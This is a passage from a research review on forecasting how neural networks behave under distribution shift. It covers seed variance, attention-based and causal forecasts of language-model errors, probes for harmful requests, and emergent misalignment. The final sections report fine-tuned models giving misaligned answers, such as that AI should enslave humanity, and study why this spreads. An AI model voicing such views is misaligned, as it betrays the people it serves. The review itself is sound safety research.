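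D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks' average accuracy on new ImageNet photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on the pixelated ones, so picking the network that did best on ordinary photographs would not have helped with pixelated ones.

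Accuracy varied much less on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 51% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The other copies could therefore be used to predict a new copy's accuracy on ObjectNet quite precisely, but would give little idea of which photographs it would get wrong.

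Language models vary between runs too, though size can reduce the variation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, continued training 80 copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, each with its last layers reset at random, on text that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they had not relearned the answer format, while the rest scored at least about 25%, the level of guessing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every run reached about 25% or more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of larger models from different seeds grow more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never do. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences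 in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

The most detailed evidence on safety behaviour comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 75 one-billion-parameter models, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They measured how often each of the 150 final models refused each of about 3,200 harmful requests, and compared the models request by request.

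The refusal patterns of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. Fixing the seed made little difference. On one dataset, repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds, because small nondeterministic differences in the computation still led to a different model.

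The overall refusal rate depended more on the data. Chang and colleagues estimate that the dataset accounts for 49% of the variance in this rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, although the dataset's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. A developer who has tested one model can therefore predict a lot about another copy made from the same pretraining run, but much less about which requests a newly pretrained model will refuse, and predicting more about either requires evidence from that model.

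### A forecast from attention

In the parenthesis experiment, this evidence came from the networks' attention heads. Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last parenthesis. At that marker, each attention head assigns every position in the input a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that position.

Call a position a violation if the running total there is below zero. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more weight than every other position, or if it does the reverse. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Almost all the networks with hierarchical heads had at least one of two types:

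- A violation-detecting head consistently gives more weight to violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more weight to violations if the running total ends below zero, and more weight to the other positions if it doesn't.

The forecast is that a network will have an OOD score above 50% if it has at least one head that is hierarchical on strings like those in training. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50%. But only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had one. The rest may have applied the nesting rule in another way, since earlier work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with its attention spread evenly over the string.

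Depth and weight decay also predict which rule a network follows, so Li and colleagues compared the two sources of information on networks held out from the fitting. The table gives the AUC (0.5 for guessing) for identifying networks that follow the nesting rule.

| Information about the network | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
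| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first test, the training settings were the best predictor. In the second, all the networks in each test group had the same depth and weight decay, so the settings could rank them only by the number of heads per layer. That number had no significant effect, so a result near 0.5 was inevitable. The test does show that attention can distinguish between networks with the same settings. The random test groups included one-layer networks, which are easy cases because they never have hierarchical heads and never learn the nesting rule, so the 0.73 is a fairer measure of what the heads contribute.

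The attention statistics in the second row include the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They don't measure nesting, but a model fitted to other networks could use them to forecast the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to understand a pattern in the activations, as long as that pattern has accompanied a certain behaviour in other networks.

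### Turning statements into questions

In a later version of the paper, Li and colleagues added a second task, in which small language models turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could get the training examples right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two are always the same word. They differ in the OOD sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

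Earlier studies had shown that the random seed matters a lot here. In one of their settings, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 six-layer models, most of which scored 100% by the main-clause rule, while some scored 0%. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that in some runs OOD accuracy fluctuated throughout training while ID accuracy stayed stable, so a forecast for such a network might be out of date after a little more training.

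Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer models that differed essentially only in their seeds. They looked for an attention head in the first three layers that, just before the model writes the question, puts more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. Fifty-nine of the models had such a head. Of these, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on OOD sentences, and the 59 included 85% of all the models that favoured it.

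These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every model would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the forecast from attention. The improvement is small, but the head is clearly informative, since the rule was much less common among models without it (about 40%).

### Removing the attention patterns

To test whether the attention patterns cause the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues forced every head in the parenthesis networks to spread its attention evenly, then measured the OOD scores again. They classified heads by their behaviour on the OOD strings. Scores tended to fall in networks with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if these heads help to apply the nesting rule, and to rise in networks with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads are more common in networks that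 follow the nesting rule, but they seem to interfere with applying it. Changing one head at a time moved scores in the same directions, but by less.

In the question task, removing the predictive heads' attention patterns changed the average OOD score by less than one percentage point. These heads predicted which rule a model would follow, but the experiment provided no evidence that they caused its output.

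The result for sign-matching heads may not apply to the forecast, which used heads classified on strings of the training kind. When Li and colleagues classified heads that way, removing the patterns tended to lower the OOD score for both types. This may be partly because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations on the OOD strings. So the experiment doesn't show that the exact sign used in the forecast suppresses the nesting rule. The question task is better evidence that a sign can help forecast a behaviour without helping to produce it.

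The effects of interventions on ID strings also poorly predicted their effects on OOD strings. Removing the attention patterns lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and across networks the effects on ID and OOD accuracy correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may have backup mechanisms that compensate for a missing head on ID strings but become unreliable on OOD ones. If so, a researcher who tested a head only on ID strings could wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

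### The population behind the forecast

These forecasts assume that the new network comes from the same population as networks whose OOD behaviour is already known, so that the same pattern goes with the same behaviour. The forecaster doesn't have to know what causes the correct label or which internal features cause the output. This is another counterexample to the strong claim, and it comes from experiments on trained networks. But someone has to run many comparable networks on the new kind of input first, and the forecast covers only that kind of input.

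The assumption would fail for the LSTMs that Li and colleagues also trained. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and, in its standard form, has no attention heads. Every LSTM had an OOD score above 60%, but anyone who applied the forecasting rule would have predicted that none follows the nesting rule, because none has a hierarchical head.

A mathematical guarantee can depend on the same assumption. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extract a circuit for each class of image, a small part of the network that carries the predictions for that class. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different domains, such as photographs and sketches, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. For 48 networks on a dataset with four domains, the score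 had a rank correlation of 0.88 with out-of-distribution accuracy.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that ranking networks by this score gives the correct order of OOD accuracy if one samples enough domains. The proof assumes that a network with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average score over all domains. They check this on the networks they tested but do not prove it. Even with this assumption, the guarantee may need many domains. If two networks' scores differ by m on average, and the difference has standard deviation σ across domains, the chance of ranking them wrongly after sampling M domains is at most

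$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}.$$

If σ is twice m, the bound is 4/M. It is 100% with four domains and reaches 10% only with 40.

A better test is to try a pattern on networks that were not used to find it. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image networks with many different settings and measured the cloud of points that each class forms in a network's representations of ID images. Networks whose clouds had a lower effective dimension tended to do worse on new classes of image. They then examined 20 publicly available architectures, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ID accuracy. Where the older weights had a higher dimension and a higher value on a related measure, they did better on other datasets. This is good evidence that the pattern holds beyond the original networks,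 whose training methods were different. However, the pattern predicts transfer, and tests on new classes usually involve training a new classifier on the network's representations. They therefore measure how useful those representations are, not what the existing network would output.

Sets of comparable large language models are expensive to produce. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models differing only in their starting weights, and each model took about 15,000 hours on a data-centre chip. Few developers could afford to train dozens of copies of a much larger model just to learn which internal patterns go with which behaviour.

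## Predicting a language model's errors from the causes of its output

The attention forecast required dozens of comparable networks, but Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) needed only one in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used a language model's activations to predict which of its answers to unfamiliar prompts would be wrong, without labelled examples of those prompts. Their main method finds a step in the model's computation that produces correct answers on familiar prompts, then checks whether the model uses the same step for each new answer.

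### Locating a step in the computation

One of their tasks asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $9? Item: $7." A simple algorithm for this task makes two checks, P and Q, and answers "yes" if both are true:

$$P = [\text{lower limit} < \text{price}], \qquad Q = [\text{price} < \text{upper limit}], \qquad \text{answer} = P \wedge Q.$$

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Researchers test this with interchange interventions. For P, the test works as follows:

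1. Run the network on a base input, such as a $3 item with limits of $5 and $9. P is false and Q is true, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, such as a $7 item with limits of $2 and $8. Here P is true.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations that are supposed to encode P with those from the source. In the algorithm, P and Q are now both true, so the network's answer should change to "yes".

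The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

P is usually spread over many activations, so a method called distributed alignment search learns where to find it. The method looks for a small set of directions in the space of activations, and adjusts them until swapping the activations along those directions changes the answers as the algorithm predicts. If the columns of R are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the swap is

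$$h_{new} = h_{base} + R R^{\top} (h_{source} - h_{base}).$$

Suppose two activations have values (1, 3) in the base run and (4, 2) in the source run, and their sum encodes P. The swap gives (2, 4). The sum is now 6, as in the source, while the difference between the activations is the same as in the base.

Huang and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They learned the directions from 10,000 pairs of familiar inputs that the model answered correctly. For the price task, they found P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, at the position of the whole-number part of the price.

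### Two ways to forecast an error

Suppose the prompt now uses pounds instead of dollars, and the model answers "yes" for a £7 item with limits of £5 and £9. Counterfactual simulation estimates whether this answer is correct in four steps:

1. Work out what the variables must have been if the model followed the algorithm. A "yes" requires both P and Q to be true.
2. Choose some verified inputs, meaning familiar ones that the model answered correctly.
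3. Insert the new run's activations for P into a verified input. If P was false there and Q was true, the answer should change from "no" to "yes". If both were already true, the answer should stay "yes".
4. Repeat this with other verified inputs, do the same for Q, and average the results. A low score predicts an error.

If V is the variable, Y the answer and B everything else in the activations, the score estimates

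$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\,[P(Y \mid V, B)].$$

If the pound sign disrupts the calculation, the model may still say "yes", but the activations for P should not clearly encode "true" and should have unreliable effects in other inputs. A "no" is harder to check, because either P or Q could be false. The model may also take a shortcut and answer "no" as soon as P is false, leaving no value of Q to check.

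Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't require running the model again on the verified inputs. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations along the located directions. The score for a new input is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any value, so an input whose activations lie close to the boundary between "P is true" and "P is false" gets a low score.

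### Results on five tasks

The other four tasks were to find the name that occurs only once in a sentence, to name the country a city is in, to answer multiple-choice exam questions, and to follow an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter when shown a passage from the books. Huang and colleagues tested two shifts for each task. They compared their methods with the model's confidence and with linear probes trained to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

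The table gives AUCs (guessing would score 0.5) for six of the ten shifts. It shows the best of four versions of confidence, the better of two probes that do not read the causal variables, and the better available figure for counterfactual simulation.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
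| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Cities: both examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exams: an extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar price questions, a probe at the end of the prompt scored higher (0.955, compared with 0.907). With another currency sign, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. An evaluator who compared the methods only on familiar data would therefore have chosen the probe, which did worse after the shift.

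The gain was small where the model's confidence was already informative. On familiar exam questions, confidence had an AUC of 0.810 and counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.785. The questions covered 57 subjects and had little in common except their multiple-choice format, so the algorithm described only how the model selects an option.

The size of the shift also mattered. In one version of the city task, the prompt first gave two examples from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the two methods performed about equally well, with an AUC of 0.933 for confidence and 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the AUC was 0.739 for confidence but still 0.931 for counterfactual simulation.

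Training an ordinary correctness probe on the causal variables was not enough to get this robustness. Its score fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency changed. Value probing had an average AUC of 0.745 over the ten shifts, hardly better than the simplest confidence score, which had 0.723. Most of the gain therefore came from inserting the variable into other inputs and observing the effect.

These AUCs measure how well a method ranks answers regardless of how common errors are, but when errors are rarer, a larger share of the method's warnings are false alarms. With the new currency sign, the model was right 91% of the time. A method with an AUC of 0.86 might catch 80% of the errors while also flagging 25% of the correct answers. Of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 72 wrong ones and 228 right ones, so about a quarter of its warnings would be justified. The warnings could still help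 in deciding which answers a person should check.

### What the forecast assumes

Counterfactual simulation assumes that the task has not changed. Huang and colleagues altered only parts of the prompt that should not affect the correct answer, so they had to know that this answer depends on the limits and the price but not on the currency sign. That is an assumption about what causes the label. If the limits were in pounds and the price in dollars, the correct answer would depend on the exchange rate, but the model might still compare the numbers as before and get a high score.

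The method also assumes that correct answers come from the same mechanism as before. If the model reaches a correct answer in another way, the method may raise a false alarm. It can also miss errors, because it can take the expected answer from the model's own output. Suppose the model reads £7.50 as 75. It will clearly encode that the price is above the £9 upper limit and answer "no". The activations for Q will then have exactly the effect the algorithm predicts for a "no", even though the answer is wrong.

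Huang and colleagues found that AUC generally rose with interchange accuracy on familiar inputs, until that accuracy was close to 100%. But some variables in earlier layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted errors under shift poorly. The model probably computes these variables easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both methods on two other language models. Each model wrote programs and then judged, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. The methods predicted whether this verdict was right. Using Python, C++ and Java, Campos and colleagues learned a six-dimensional set of directions that controlled the verdict in one language, then tested the forecasts in another. The first assumption holds here because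 whether a program solves a problem is the same question in every language.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | Qwen3-Coder-30B, new language | gpt-oss-20b, same language | gpt-oss-20b, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

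On Qwen3-Coder, value probing had a modest advantage in a new language, beating the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). On gpt-oss, the other model tested, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one.

The methods no longer predicted errors when the kind of problem changed. After training on programming-contest puzzles, they were tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, and their AUCs on Qwen3-Coder were between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence had an AUC of 0.55.

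The experiment on gpt-oss also shows that passing a causal test does not guarantee that a set of directions will help predict errors. In some of the model's deeper layers, swapping the learned directions produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. Yet value probes on those directions had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than probes on random directions. These directions may encode only the verdict the model has reached, which could look the same whether it is right or wrong. On Qwen3-Coder, the directions that controlled the verdict carried information about errors, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for random directions. Campos and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check a set of directions on held-out data before using it to predict errors.

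### Many explanations for one network

Another problem is that a network may pass the causal tests for several different algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

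They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and then for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that encode their intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. In all, this small network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

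As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but did not generally reduce it to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

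Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to be useful, for example for prediction. Even on that view, the choice between explanations matters if they lead to different forecasts, and circuits that give the same outputs on the tested inputs can differ on others, as the sine and the polynomial did. The counts don't measure how often this happens, but they show that a perfect score on the causal tests doesn't identify a single mechanism whose persistence would guarantee correct answers.

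### Neuron groups in pretrained models

These networks were tiny, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a similar question about pretrained language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The study follows up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a much larger model correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" when researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz instead selected groups of 12 neurons in the smaller models and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group.

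The main experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as his father's killer. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
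|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the model came to prefer the first-step answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons needed for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions where two separate subsets each had this effect | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last row counts only questions where the full group changed the preferred answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model only slightly preferred the correct answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the data.

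The groups kept their effects when the question was reworded. Across all subsets, the effects on the original and reworded questions had a rank correlation of about 0.98. The same neurons had little effect on questions about other subjects. On a scale where 1 is the effect needed to erase the model's preference for the correct answer, the full group's median effect was 1.5 to 1.9 on its own question and 0.1 to 0.2 on others. So evidence about a neuron group may support a forecast for reworded versions of the same question, but not for questions about other subjects.

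Another experiment shows that a model can depend on such a group of neurons being active even when a forecaster can't use them to tell one question from another. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from a question about a different capital had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that they encoded anything about a particular city.

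The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and it covers only subsets of neurons that Yavuz had already selected. It also measured the effect of the separate subsets on the model's preference between two answers, not on the text the model would write. It is still good evidence that the non-uniqueness Méloux and colleagues found also occurs outside toy networks.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders under shift

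Finding a causal variable takes a lot of work, and researchers have hoped to avoid that work by using a general-purpose dictionary of features, which a sparse autoencoder is meant to provide. The autoencoder represents a network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. A probe that used only a few such features might ignore accidental correlations and so work better when the data distribution shifts.

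In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter language model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training prompts.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

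Part of the reason is that the autoencoder lost information that mattered more under shift. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations that the autoencoder had reconstructed from its features. The AUC of these probes was about 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations for familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower for the new ones. The autoencoder may also have lacked a clean feature for harmful intent, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Accidental correlations can also have their own features, in which case using fewer features does not remove them.

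The autoencoder did help find a flaw in the data. One of its features responded to question marks and separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent result depended partly on someone first noticing them. They point out that other researchers found similar flaws without an autoencoder.

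*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that earlier positive results each examined a single example in detail, with comparisons of varying rigour. The paper tested sparse autoencoders on many datasets. It reports that they sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement over the standard methods alone.

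Linear probes detect harmful requests well, but they may not be reliable for other tasks. Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a program was correct. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe applied to the activations before the model had written any code had an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for one applied after the model had processed the finished program. Much of the apparent signal of correctness therefore reflected how hard the problem was. Such a probe can help decide which problems need checking, but it is little use for choosing between two solutions to the same problem. A probe trained to detect one property may instead detect another that correlates with it in the training data.

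### Choosing between causal and non-causal evidence

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to reach its answers can reliably signal its behaviour. The parenthesis experiment is evidence that other features can too, because attention patterns predicted which rule a network would follow even where removing them did not weaken the network's tendency to follow it. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where correlational studies can link traits such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers before the mechanism is known.

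Li and colleagues could check their sign against other networks, but Huang and colleagues had only one network and no labels for the unfamiliar prompts. They instead trusted a sign because of its causal role in the network's output.

A forecaster who knows how well different signs have predicted errors under similar shifts should generally prefer the one with the best results on held-out cases, whether or not it is causal. Causal evidence is more useful when there is only one network, the task has a known algorithm, and the shift changes only details that the algorithm ignores. For a mild shift and short, fixed-form answers, the model's confidence may do just as well and takes almost no effort to measure.

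Counterfactual simulation comes closer than any earlier method to supporting the strong claim about causal features. It needs assumptions about the causes of both the label and the output. Those assumptions made a large difference when the currency changed, but none with the examples from Vietnam, where confidence predicted the errors equally well without them.

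## Emergent misalignment and forecasts made before fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues forecast the errors of a model that already existed. A developer who is about to fine-tune a model would like a forecast of type (d), which covers how the model will behave afterwards, including on questions unlike anything in the new training data. One experiment surprised researchers and showed how hard such forecasts can be.

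In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions.

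Flawed code alone did not produce the effect. A referee notes in the paper's *Peer Review File* that the effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. It also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but Nature Asia says it is unclear how the effect spreads between tasks. Betley and colleagues call for a science of alignment that can predict when and why an intervention will cause misaligned behaviour.

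### Distance from the training prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is predictable from the model as it was before fine-tuning. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied parenthesis-checking networks.) Their forecast has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompts in the fine-tuning data. Record the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt, and average them to get a centre μ.
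2. Run the original model on a new prompt x and record its activations h(x) at the same place.
3. Calculate the distance between them, d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ). The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Predict that, after fine-tuning, the model will give its most harmful answers to the prompts with the smallest distances.

Li and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. For new prompts, they randomly sampled 2,000 from Chatbot Arena, a collection of questions that people have put to chatbots. Some requests, such as a simple translation, may leave no room for a harmful answer, so they kept only the 822 prompts that a small model answered harmfully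 when told to be evil. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then rated the harmfulness of each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100.

The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. For the same models before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so closer prompts were not already getting noticeably more harmful answers.

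### What the correlation can support

The figure of −0.73 describes averages over groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bins' average scores. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relation is linear with normally distributed noise, a correlation of r between single prompts becomes

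$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1 - r^2)/20}}$$

between averages of 20. A correlation of −0.23 would then become about −0.73, even though distance explained only about 5% of the variation between single prompts. The method can therefore help a developer decide which kinds of prompt to test first, but it may say little about any particular prompt.

Some of the choices behind the figure also needed results from the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation for each combination. The correlation was negative across many layers, so this choice didn't create the pattern, but someone who had to pick a layer in advance would probably do a little worse. The distance measure also mattered, since using straight-line distance instead of the cosine made the correlation positive for Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code. That model's activations all pointed in similar directions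 but varied greatly in length, so the straight-line distance mostly measured length.

The harmfulness scores are only moderately reliable. On 200 answers, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, and its average agreement with two other language models was about the same. Random errors in the scores would usually weaken correlations calculated from them, but a systematic bias could strengthen them, for instance if GPT-5.4 rated advice more harshly than other kinds of answer.

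All the main test prompts came from a single source, and distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt gives the model. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate this freedom. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, but for insecure code there was no strong tendency. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used a similar rating, asking a language model to judge from the prompt alone how much room it left for a coherent but harmful answer. Prompts with more room had higher rates of misalignment after fine-tuning. For the advice datasets, a forecaster might therefore get some of the information that distance provides without looking at activations.

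Activations can also predict the scores of individual questions, but this requires more data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured each question's activations along 150 random directions before fine-tuning, then fitted a predictor of how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation on held-out questions. Fitting the predictor required the fine-tuned model's scores on many other questions, so it could forecast scores on new questions only after the model had been fine-tuned. They tested it only on two Qwen models.

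### Advice written as code

If distance matters, changing the form of the training data should change how far misalignment spreads, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting datasets. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect their eligibility to donate blood, and the assistant wrongly says they must give up both for six months. The rewritten version puts similar advice inside a computer program.

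They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which an earlier study had found could cause emergent misalignment. An assistant that had told the user of its "soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos" now wrote a function that returned those words. They also turned the insecure code into advice. In one original example, a check meant to accept only a company's own web addresses also accepted some belonging to other people. In the new version, a user asks how to write such a check, and the assistant recommends the flawed one and dismisses the correction as fussiness.

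The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions in every model and dataset tested, with an average reduction of 52.5%. The distance account predicts this, because the test questions were in ordinary prose. The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the data themselves. But rewriting an answer as code may also make it less harmful or harder to learn from, and either could reduce misalignment.

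Askin and colleagues separated form from topic more systematically. They built 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). After fine-tuning a model on harmful answers from one combination, they tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. Someone who expected bad medical advice to affect mainly medical questions would therefore have missed where misalignment spread most.

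The same pattern appeared with artificial data, for which the researchers had set how similar the topics and tasks were. Misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had already learned well, though this comparison covered only six tasks.

When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned models again on good answers, the effects did not follow the same pattern. Data from almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. If fine-tuning mainly affected prompts close to its own data, good answers about summarising sports articles should have done little to reduce misalignment in medical advice. Distance from the fine-tuning data therefore can't be the only thing that determines how far a change in behaviour spreads.

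### A shared misalignment direction

Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025. They computed a direction in activation space by taking a misaligned model's average activations on its harmful answers and subtracting the average on its harmless ones. Directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and removing the direction from a model's activations reduced misalignment. If every harmful dataset shifts a model's activations in the same direction, a developer who has found it once could use it to detect or suppress misalignment from datasets nobody has tried yet.

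Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in different formats. The table gives the average cosine between directions from two versions of the same original model.

| Original model | Datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
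| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
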